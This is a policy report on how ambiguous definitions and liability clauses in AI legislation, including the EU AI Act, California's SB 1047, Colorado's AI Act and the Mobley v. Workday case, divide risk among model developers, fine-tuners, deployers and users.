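# How drafting ambiguity in AI bills shifts risk between developers, deployers and users

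## How a liability clause places risk

Liability law determines who pays when something goes wrong. An artificial intelligence system can give bad investment advice, reject a qualified job applicant or make a company's network vulnerable to attack, and several firms have usually helped build and run it. A legislature regulating AI must choose which of them has to prevent the harm, how careful they must be, and whether the victim is compensated if they fail. It often makes those choices in a few dozen words, and when the wording is unclear, someone still bears the resulting risk.

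Legislatures now write many such clauses. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer on AI legislation.

### One loss, four parties

A laboratory, L, trains a language model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. This makes the model open-weight. A firm, F, downloads it and fine-tunes it into a trading assistant by training it further on F's own data. A broker, B, offers the assistant to its clients. One client, C, follows a recommendation and loses money.

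L is a developer, meaning whoever trains or builds a model or system. F is both a developer, because it built the assistant, and a downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes a model that another party made. B is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an AI system to use under its own authority. C is the user, the person who operates or relies on the deployed system.

Statutes use different terms. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for what this report would usually call a developer. The 2021 draft of the Act defined a "user" as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity (Yesiltuna, 2026). This covers B but not C. The final text keeps the definition almost unchanged but calls the same party a "deployer". Anyone who read the draft's "user" in the everyday sense would have assigned the broker's duties to the customer.

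Each of the four could have prevented the loss. L could have trained the model to be more cautious about financial claims, F could have tested the assistant on more market conditions, B could have capped the size of orders, and C could have checked the advice. In such cases tort law, the branch of law on compensation for wrongs, traditionally places liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein apply the idea to a chatbot's false medical advice and concede that reasonable people will disagree about who that party is. As a starting point, they suggest holding developers and deployers liable for a system's unpredictable failures, and end users liable for deliberate misuse. On that view C's loss belongs somewhere among L, F and B, and a drafter still has to decide how to divide it.

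### Duties to the state and debts to the injured

A regulatory duty is an obligation owed to the state and enforced by a public authority, while civil liability is an obligation to compensate a person who was harmed. If a statute requires F to document the assistant's risks and F fails to do so, a regulator can fine F, but C may receive none of the fine. To claim compensation, C needs a separate civil rule or a court willing to count the breach as evidence that F was careless.

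The two main forms of civil liability are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the ordinary form of fault liability, a defendant pays only if it failed to take the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts weigh how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the potential harm was, and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on US state bills, notes that victims under strict liability need not prove any particular careless act. That matters a good deal to C, because showing what F did wrong while fine-tuning a model that F itself may not fully understand would take experts, documents and money.

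Contracts then move the cost again. A large broker may well demand an indemnity from a small F, meaning that F agrees to bear the broker's liability. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, US software vendors long kept their exposure low with warranty disclaimers and contractual limits, but courts have begun to look past these. In a 2019 case, a vendor of tenant-screening software argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords alone controlled the screening criteria, and the court rejected the argument. So when a clause leaves the division of liability between F and B open, the party with more bargaining power decides it first, and a judge does so some years later.

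### Three kinds of unclear wording

Lawyers often use "ambiguous" for anything unclear. *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (Solum, 2010) separates ambiguity from vagueness. A term is ambiguous if it has more than one sense, as "cool" can mean cold or stylish. It is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does for a man of five feet eleven. Context usually settles an ambiguity. Vagueness in a constitution, Solum's main subject, always requires a further decision by whoever applies the text, and the same seems true of most statutes. A text can also fail to address a case that will arise. Drafting ambiguity, in the broad sense, includes all three.

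If a statute makes "the developer of the model behind a financial assistant" pay for losses, it could mean L, which trained the original model, or F, which fine-tuned it. L and F may then both insure against the same loss, or each may leave the precautions to the other. If the statute instead requires F to take "reasonable care" in testing, it clearly binds F, but nobody can say in advance whether five years of market data is enough. If it puts duties only on whoever trains a model from scratch and whoever offers an assistant to the public, F has no duties under it because F did neither.

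If an AI statute is silent on liability, a victim may still be able to sue under ordinary tort law. AI Frontiers gives the example of a federal judge who let a mother's suit over her son's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, on claims that included negligence and product liability. But the victim would then depend on a court's willingness to extend old rules, and would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether it will.

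Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure ambiguity in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They take a rule, collect concrete cases, and ask a panel of people with different stakes whether the rule permits or prohibits each one. If x is the average verdict, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the case scores 4x(1 − x). A panel split nine to one scores 0.36 and an even split scores 1. A panel in which everybody is undecided also scores 1, so the measure captures a rule's silence on a case as well as disagreement about it. Their example of silence is a school rule that students cannot use AI for homework, applied to a student who quizzes herself with AI on course material. The method is new, and although scores from simulated panels tracked those from human ones, the human comparison covered only one topic, university speech policies. Still,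 a drafter could learn something about a clause's ambiguity by putting the story of L, F, B and C to a dozen lawyers.

Some unclear wording is deliberate. The legal lexicographer Bryan Garner treats ambiguity in the strict sense as a drafting fault, but vague words such as "reasonable" and "substantial" as often useful. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons for leaving a statute open. Legislators who disagree can each vote for the reading they prefer, and the text can adapt as circumstances change. Agencies then narrow it through rules and guidance. There is some evidence against the first reason. When Dong and colleagues scored statements from two large public discussions, the more ambiguous ones did not win broader support. But the participants were members of the public reacting to proposals, and legislators trading votes may behave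 differently.

Unclear clauses can cause three relevant problems. A chilling effect occurs when a party gives up lawful and useful activity because its legal consequences are uncertain. For example, F might drop the assistant, or L might stop publishing weights. A regulatory gap occurs when the text makes no party responsible for a harm, so C bears the loss. Forum-shopping is choosing a court, regulator or place of business because its rules are more favourable. F would be doing this if it moved to a country because its statute does not mention fine-tuning.

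### Why a vague standard can produce too much care or too little

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that vague legal standards can make firms either more or less careful. In the paper's model, a firm chooses a level of care before a court decides how much the law required. A firm that fell short pays for all the harm, including harm that the required care would not have prevented. The model assumes that the firm cares about money and is neutral towards risk.

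F can choose among four levels of testing, numbered 0 to 3. They cost 0, 10, 20 and 30, and leave expected harm to customers of 50, 30, 18 and 14. Level 2 is best for everyone together because its testing cost and remaining harm add up to 38, the lowest total of the four.

| Care level | Cost of care | Expected harm | Care plus harm | F's cost: clear standard at level 2 | F's cost: vague standard, demanding courts | F's cost: vague standard, weak enforcement |
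|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 | **22** |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | **38** | **20** | 34.4 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 30 | **31.4** | 32.8 |

If the law clearly requires level 2 care, F chooses level 2 and pays 20, because less care would make it liable for all the harm and more care would bring it no benefit.

Now suppose the standard is vague and F thinks its chance of losing in court is 1 at level 0, 0.95 at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0.1 at level 3. F picks level 3, at an expected cost of 31.4. Moving from level 2 to level 3 is a waste for society, because 10 of extra care prevents only 4 of harm. But the move saves F 3.2 because the harm shrinks (0.8 of 4) and 9.8 because its chance of paying for the remaining 14 drops from 0.8 to 0.1, a total of 13.

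In the last column, F's chances of paying are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and F picks level 1. Moving up to level 2 would cost 10 in care and prevent 12 of harm, so it is worth doing overall. But F has only a 0.4 chance of paying at level 1, so preventing that harm saves it an expected 4.8. Its chance of paying for the remaining 18 of harm also falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which saves another 1.8. F would spend 10 to save 6.6, so it stays at level 1.

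Calfee and Craswell's general result has the same two parts. Write *x* for how much risk the firm takes, *H* for expected harm and *p* for the chance of liability, both of which rise with *x*. At the socially best level, the firm's gain from taking a little more risk is

(1 − *p*)·*H′* − *p′*·*H*

where the primes mark rates of increase. The first term is the extra harm the firm expects to escape paying for, and it pulls towards too little care. The second is the added chance of paying the whole bill, and it pulls towards too much. The second grows with the size of the bill, so excess care is likeliest where expected harm is large and further precautions barely reduce it. Errors in the two directions need not cancel out, either. Courts that are right on average, and as likely to ask too much as too little, can still produce too much care.

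How far this holds depends on the damages rule. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of this literature, reports that people generally take too much care unless courts vary greatly in their views. But Kahan and Grady objected that a careless defendant should owe only for harm that the missing care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, the law requires an eleven-foot fence around a cricket ground and the owner builds a ten-foot one. The owner should not pay for a ball that clears the fence at twenty feet, since the required fence would not have stopped it either.

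Under that rule, F is no longer overcautious. With the demanding courts, there is a 0.7 chance that the court requires exactly level 3 and a 0.1 chance that it requires more. At level 2, F would owe 4 if the court requires level 3 and at most 18 if it requires more. F's total cost is therefore at most 24.6 at level 2, against at least 30 at level 3, so it stays at level 2. With weak enforcement, the rule does not help, and F still stops at level 1 or below.

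Schwartz suspects that courts follow Kahan and Grady when they can separate the harms, and otherwise make the defendant pay for all of them. The harms are easy to separate in the cricket ball case. It is harder to tell whether another month of testing would have stopped the particular recommendation that C followed, and many AI cases will probably look more like C's.

In this model, a vague standard can also drive a firm out of the market. Suppose F would earn 30 from the assistant before paying for care or damages. Under the clear standard it keeps 10. Under the vague standard with demanding courts, its best option costs 31.4, so it withdraws. This may not be a chilling effect, because the assistant costs 38 in care and harm even at the best level of care. Strict liability would charge F the full 38, and F would withdraw even without legal uncertainty. The withdrawal destroys value only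 if customers value the assistant at more than 8 above what they pay for it, a figure that complaints about chilled innovation rarely include.

F would do better under a clear rule demanding level 3, which costs it 30, than under the vague one. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* makes the same point about large, well-advised companies, which lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. Industry may therefore ask for clearer rules without seeking more lenient ones.

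A drafter who must keep a vague standard can adjust the damages instead. Under demanding courts, setting damages at three-quarters of the harm instead of all of it brings F back to level 2, but the cost is then 30.8, so a firm earning 30 still leaves. Under weak enforcement, doubling the damages brings F up to level 2. Doubling is the less reliable fix. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on research into deterrence, argue that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and they note that victims with small losses or no lawyer, who may include C, often never sue.

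With some duties, such as filing a report, a firm either complies or does not. Schwartz describes a separate group of models for such choices, in which errors of both kinds weaken compliance because a firm may be penalized despite obeying the rule or escape penalty despite breaking it. He also warns that there was almost no evidence on how often courts err or how firms respond.

### The laws and bills

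The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts mainly regulatory duties on their providers and deployers. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in general since 2 August 2026. However, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and one finished standard.

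The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, with a special category, the open-source steward, for bodies such as foundations that support open-source software without selling it. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and manufacturers' reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. Most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. The Commission issued more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding, though the authorities that enforce the Act are expected to look to it.

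The EU Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, is a civil liability law that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The revision expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law.

California's SB 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it that August after several rounds of amendment, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its amendment history, including the submissions that prompted the changes, is unusually detailed.

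None of the financial AI bills in the US Congress is law. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act of 2023 addressed who is responsible for what a trading or advice model does. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, first introduced in 2024, would let financial firms test AI under waivers from existing rules.

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the act to June 2026, then rewrote it in 2026 with SB 26-189.

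The 2026 proposals on AI agents concern systems that carry out tasks, such as placing orders, with little supervision. They would be the most relevant texts if F's assistant had bought the shares itself and C had never seen the recommendation.

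## Naming the responsible parties

A court or regulator applying an AI statute has to decide which of the statute's roles each party fills. A party that fills none of them has no obligations under that statute, however much it contributed to the harm. L trained the model behind C's loss, F fine-tuned it and B offered it to clients, but whether any of them is responsible under the statute depends first on how it defines these roles.

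### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks), or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges. L is therefore the provider of the model even though it gives the weights away, and F is the provider of the assistant.

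Branding can change who counts as the provider. Suppose B commissions the assistant from F and launches it as B's own product. B is now the provider, because it had the system developed and put its own name on it. F's name appears nowhere, so F can argue that it is not a provider at all. Whether that argument works depends partly on whether the phrase about the name, which comes at the end of the definition, applies to both marketing and putting into service or only to the latter.

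B is the deployer, and C, who is investing private savings, falls under the definition's exception for personal non-professional activity. The Act's article on scope repeats the exception but requires the activity to be "purely" personal, a word the definition lacks. If C manages household savings and a small firm's spare cash through the same account, C could be exempt under one provision but not the other.

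The European Commission's 2021 proposal called deployers "users". The word was most misleading in the transparency article, which required providers of high-risk systems to give "users" instructions meant for a business deploying the system, such as a broker. The Council, which represents the member states, kept "user" in its December 2022 version. The European Parliament proposed "deployer" in its June 2023 negotiating position, and the final Act adopted it.

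The Parliament also wanted to define "affected persons", meaning people subject to a system that someone else operates. An example is a job applicant who is rejected by an employer's software and may never learn that the software exists. The 2021 proposal had no term for such people. The final Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation of some decisions but never defines the term.

### Developers in California, anyone who "uses" in Colorado

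California's SB 1047 put its main duties on developers. The version the legislature passed defined a developer as someone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but it placed no duties on deployers or ordinary users.

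The advantage of this approach is that few firms could have doubted their role. The bill as introduced defined a developer much more loosely, as a person who creates, owns "or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, which is circular in a law meant to decide who is responsible. The disadvantage of the tighter approach is that it leaves out the parties closest to the customer. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions become blunter the further upstream they apply, and L cannot easily know what a broker several steps away will do with its model.

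Colorado's original act went further by covering businesses that use high-risk AI systems. The bill that became the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), defined a deployer as a person doing business in the state who deploys a high-risk system, and "deploy" as "to use". A developer was a person doing business there who develops an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. *AI Policy Defined*, a guide by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, describes the use-based definition as straightforward but very broad. It could cover a bank screening loan applicants, an HR platform reviewing résumés or a landlord scoring tenants.

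| Party | EU AI Act | SB 1047 as passed | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer, if training exceeded both thresholds | Developer, with duties only if its system is high-risk |
| F, fine-tuned it into an assistant | Provider of an AI system | Developer only if L's model exceeded the thresholds and fine-tuning cost over $10 million | Developer |
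| B, offers the assistant to clients | Deployer, and also provider if the assistant is B's own brand | No role | Deployer, if offering the assistant counts as "using" it |
| C, follows the recommendation | No role as a private investor, deployer if trading professionally | No role | No role as a private investor, possibly deployer if trading as a business |

C cannot recover the money under any of these role definitions, because they determine only who can be liable, and the rest of each statute limits what they can be liable for. The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice, so B would be a deployer with few duties. SB 1047 covered catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Colorado's act covered discrimination, which does not include giving everyone equally bad recommendations.

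### Too many roles, too few, or everyone at once

Statutes that divide duties between developers and deployers usually assume that these are different firms, but F would be both if it instead offered the assistant directly to the public. Colorado's act required developers to give deployers documentation about training data, testing and known risks. A firm in both roles would have had to give this documentation to itself, so the act excused it from this duty unless it also supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer.

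This is sensible, but although the attorney general could demand the developer's documentation, a firm that never had to write any would have nothing to hand over. The attorney general would have had to rely on the impact assessment that F owed as a deployer. A drafter who merges two roles should therefore check whether anyone else was relying on the paperwork this removes.

F, which sits between L and B, had a different problem. Colorado's act had only two roles and made F a developer, so F had to summarise the data used to train the system. But F downloaded L's weights and may know very little about that data. L had to share such information only if its own product was a high-risk system, which a general language model may not be. The bill as introduced addressed this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document them for firms that build on them. The amended bill dropped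 that requirement, along with the definition of a general-purpose model, but kept F's duty to summarise the data.

Some legislators have tried adding roles. According to MultiState, an early version of Virginia's HB 2094 defined "integrators", firms that build someone else's AI system into software they sell. The legislature removed the provisions before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed. A Texas proposal had a category of "distributors" for sellers of AI systems. As of MultiState's writing, no state had enacted either role. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI ecosystem into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and argue that laws work better the more precisely they identify the party best placed to prevent the harm. But each new role also gives firms another boundary to argue about. For example, a firm that builds another company's model into a product and also retrains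 the model is both an integrator and a developer.

A definition can also cover nearly everyone. If deploying means using, B deploys the assistant to serve its clients, F deploys it if it runs on F's servers, and C deploys it too, perhaps through a company that does business in Colorado. If the system is high-risk, each of them would have to run a risk-management programme and assess the same system. The FAIRR Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" could have a similarly broad effect in finance.

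Colorado used its definition of "high-risk" to limit the number of deployers. The definition excluded tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers unless they made, or were a substantial factor in, a consequential decision. Bills in other states set different thresholds. MultiState reports that a Maryland bill required the AI's output to be the "principal basis" of the decision, while a Massachusetts bill required only that the output "materially influence" it. A firm that used a résumé-ranking tool as one consideration among several could have been a deployer under the Massachusetts bill and had no duties under the Maryland bill, even if both had defined "deployer" identically.

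The opposite failure leaves no party fully responsible for a harm. A judge described an example in a case about hiring software. A vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers do not know it does this. The employers lack the intent required for a claim of intentional discrimination, and the vendor, which has that intent, says it is not an employer. The applicants would still have a claim against the employers over the tool's disproportionate effect, which needs no proof of intent, but under Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination, they could not win compensatory or punitive damages that way.

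### How a court filled an unclear role: *Mobley v. Workday*

Judge Rita Lin heard the case against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023 under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

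Those statutes bind employers and employment agencies and define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, but they do not mention software vendors. Workday argued that none of these terms covered it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) accepted that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But it held that Workday could plausibly be an agent, because Mobley alleged that its customers had handed over to it a traditional function of employers, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance.

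Lin asked which function the employer had delegated, and gave no weight to whether a person or a program performed it. She cited an older case in which an outside administrator was liable for a benefits scheme that paid women less. She reasoned that if software were treated differently, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. She also cited the rule that courts should read anti-discrimination statutes broadly to serve their purpose.

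Under her test, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent of an employer that used the program to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor would an email provider that delivers the rejections. Colorado's drafters also used spreadsheets as an example in setting the limits of their law. The hard cases are tools that rank or suggest candidates, because a vendor may not know whether its customers treat the output as advice or as the decision.

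The role a court assigns also affects what the victim has to prove. Mobley first sued Workday under California's employment law for aiding and abetting its customers. That claim failed in 2024 because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of the discrimination. The plaintiffs later sued under the same law on the theory that Workday was an agent. In June 2026, Judge Lin let those claims proceed and rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under California precedent, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so an applicant who cannot tell which employer did what can still sue the vendor.

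Regulators can also fill a gap, though less durably. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. The agency cited guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), whereas the statutes still contain the words "any agent of".

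In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action open to applicants over forty, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to refuse to certify further nationwide classes, which it says would include millions of applicants. Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of those who joined. It also says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each chooses which screening features to switch on and how to configure them.

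If agency depends on what each employer delegated, Workday could be an agent for one customer and an ordinary vendor for another, and a court might have to decide which it was separately for each job. Few rejected applicants could afford to bring such a case alone.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated. No court has made a final decision on whether Workday is an agent either, because the 2024 ruling took Mobley's allegations as true. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

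## Deciding when responsibility passes to someone who modifies a model

A statute's definitions assign roles when a product first goes on sale, but AI products keep changing afterwards. F retrains its tools, B adjusts their settings, and a stranger fine-tunes a copy of L's model. A drafter has to decide how much someone must change a product before they take over its maker's duties, and which duties the maker still has once they do. If responsibility passes too easily, a broker that alters a setting takes on a manufacturer's paperwork, but if it hardly ever passes, L is responsible for whatever strangers do to its model.

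The EU handles changes to high-risk systems in Article 25 of the AI Act and changes to general-purpose models in guidelines. California's SB 1047 used a fixed amount of computing as the dividing line.

### Becoming a provider under Article 25

Investment advice is not on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 25 does not apply to C's loss. Suppose F also sells a tool that scores people's creditworthiness, a use the list does include, and B uses it to decide which clients may borrow money to buy shares. F is the provider and B the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists three events that would make B, or any distributor, importer or other third party, the provider instead.

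The simplest case is rebranding. If B puts its own name on F's tool after F has put it on the market, B becomes the provider, "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. That phrase could plausibly mean that B and F can agree that F stays the provider in law, or only that B can pay F to do the compliance work while B still answers to the regulator. The difference matters if F does the work badly and then goes bankrupt, because on the first reading the regulator may have nobody left to fine.

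B also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" and the tool remains high-risk. Before selling the tool, F must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's high-risk requirements. A change is substantial if that assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose that F assessed. B would then need a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

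*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If its HR department starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the changes together are probably a substantial modification. It is unclear whether smaller changes meet the definition. For example, the department might extend the system to every vacancy the company advertises, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy between demographic groups. It might also change the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets interviews without altering the code or training data.

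Schnurr points out that vendors can choose how broadly to define the scope of their first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to repeat the work later. If F's assessment allows for customers retraining the credit tool every year, B can retrain it and remain a deployer, with F responsible for the result. If the assessment covers only the tool as shipped, the same retraining could make B the provider. B can find the planned changes in the instructions for use but has little say over what F puts there.

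The definition also applies to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarm. The first vendor retrains its system on data from newer patients, within limits declared in advance, so the change does not count as substantial. The alarm may now work less well, because it receives scores unlike the ones its vendor tested it on. Each vendor keeps its existing duties, but none of those duties clearly covers the combination, and the patients bear the risk.

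The last route to becoming a provider is to change the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. A company that licenses a chatbot and builds a CV-filtering tool on it clearly does this, even though it has not altered the chatbot itself. The rule is much less clear when a company licenses the chatbot for all its staff and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Treating that as a change of purpose would make a great many ordinary employers providers of high-risk systems, but otherwise an employer could get most of the effect of a screening tool without the duties attached to one. Schnurr adds that an AI agent might start doing high-risk work without anyone having chosen that purpose, and a clause about someone who modifies the purpose does not fit that case well.

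Article 25 has a separate rule for products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of the product and goes on sale with it under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the provider, even if another company wrote the software.

### What the first provider still owes

When B takes over, F stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", but it must help B comply. The original article required F to provide "the necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access", with little further detail. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, kept those phrases and added that, where relevant, F must give B technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, tell B about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing and validation. F can still protect its trade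 secrets, so the two may well disagree about how much documentation is sufficient.

A provider is exempt from these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, so chatbot vendors have a strong incentive to include one. An employer that ignores the sentence and turns the chatbot into a CV filter then has all the duties of a provider, but no right under this paragraph to the documents it needs to fulfil them. Schnurr notes that the Act does not say where the restriction must appear or whether the vendor must back it up with technical safeguards. The exemption probably does not help F, whose credit tool is already high-risk and so cannot be changed into a high-risk system.

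The opt-out also contains a drafting slip. It says that "this paragraph" does not apply, but that paragraph includes the sentence releasing the first provider. Read literally, the opt-out leaves a vendor that forbids high-risk uses as a provider alongside the employer that ignored the ban. A court would probably not read it that way, because the rest of the opt-out refers only to cooperation and documents.

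The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component of it must also set out in a written agreement what information and help the provider will get. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components, so this duty clearly covers L if F builds the credit tool on L's model. The duty has no opt-out, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses would still owe it. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Because L published its weights for anyone to download, it may owe written agreements to firms it does not know about.

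Even a willing original provider may not know that anyone needs its help. According to Schnurr, the Act does not seem to require a modifier to notify the original provider, and a company that sells access to a general-purpose system online cannot realistically monitor what every customer does with it.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing guidelines

These rules do not bind anyone yet, because the Omnibus, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them less than a week before they were due to apply. It was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and guidance. The Council and Parliament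 chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply to F's credit tool from December 2027. Firms now know when the rules will start, but that may be before the standards and guidance are ready.

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised guidelines "in the course of 2026" on responsibilities along the value chain, and separate guidelines on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates the promise to 4 December 2025. Schnurr's paper of June 2026 still treated both as forthcoming. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on the Portuguese government's digital website, recorded a consultation until 23 June on guidance covering Article 25. As of August, it gave no date for the guidance on substantial modification. No final version of either seems to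 have appeared since.

### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Article 25 concerns AI systems. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models such as L's. These have applied since August 2025, but the Act does not say who owes them after someone fine-tunes the model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap by treating a modifier as a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

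That is a vague standard, so the Commission added a number. If *O* is the number of computing operations used to train the original model and *M* the number used to modify it, the modifier is a provider when

*M* > *O* / 3

A modifier that cannot be expected to know or estimate *O*, the original model's training compute, uses a fallback threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.33×10^24, a third of that figure. Otherwise it is about 3.33×10^22, a third of the 10^23 operations above which the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose.

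The consequences are milder than under Article 25. F would have to document only its own modification, for example by adding its new data sources to L's existing documentation, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that L also keeps its duties for the original model, so both firms may have to comply. The final guidelines also clarified that the threshold applies only to downstream firms. L can retrain its own model to any extent and it still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

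According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Few firms that fine-tune a large model use close to a third of its original training compute, the Commission's threshold, so almost all of them can tell in advance that they are outside the rule. But compute is a rough measure of what a modification does. A short training run on a small dataset can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its risk a great deal and uses a tiny fraction of the threshold. The general standard might still cover such a change, since the Commission calls its threshold "indicative", but a firm that relied on the threshold would have a good argument that it had followed the guidelines.

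A firm that modifies a model only for its own use may be exempt, regardless of how much compute it uses. Schnurr notes that the exemption, which comes from the Act's preamble, does not apply if the internal process is "essential" to a service for outsiders, if it affects people's rights or if the model has systemic risk. A back-office model could gradually lose the exemption as a customer-facing service comes to depend on it.

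### SB 1047's derivative models

SB 1047's drafters wanted the developer of a very large model to remain responsible for copies and modified versions, which the bill called derivatives, so they had to say when that responsibility ended.

The bill as introduced in February 2024 counted any copy of a model, modified or not, as a derivative, along with any combination of the model with other software. It excluded only models trained entirely independently. If F had retrained L's model for months until little of its original behaviour was left, the result would still have counted as a derivative of L's model. Open-source developers objected that they cannot control what others do with a model once they have published its weights. A firm that keeps its model on its own servers can at least cut off a customer.

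In May the drafters added a rule that a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. By July they had replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. In August they added a minimum cost. Under the bill the legislature passed, a person who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the run used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

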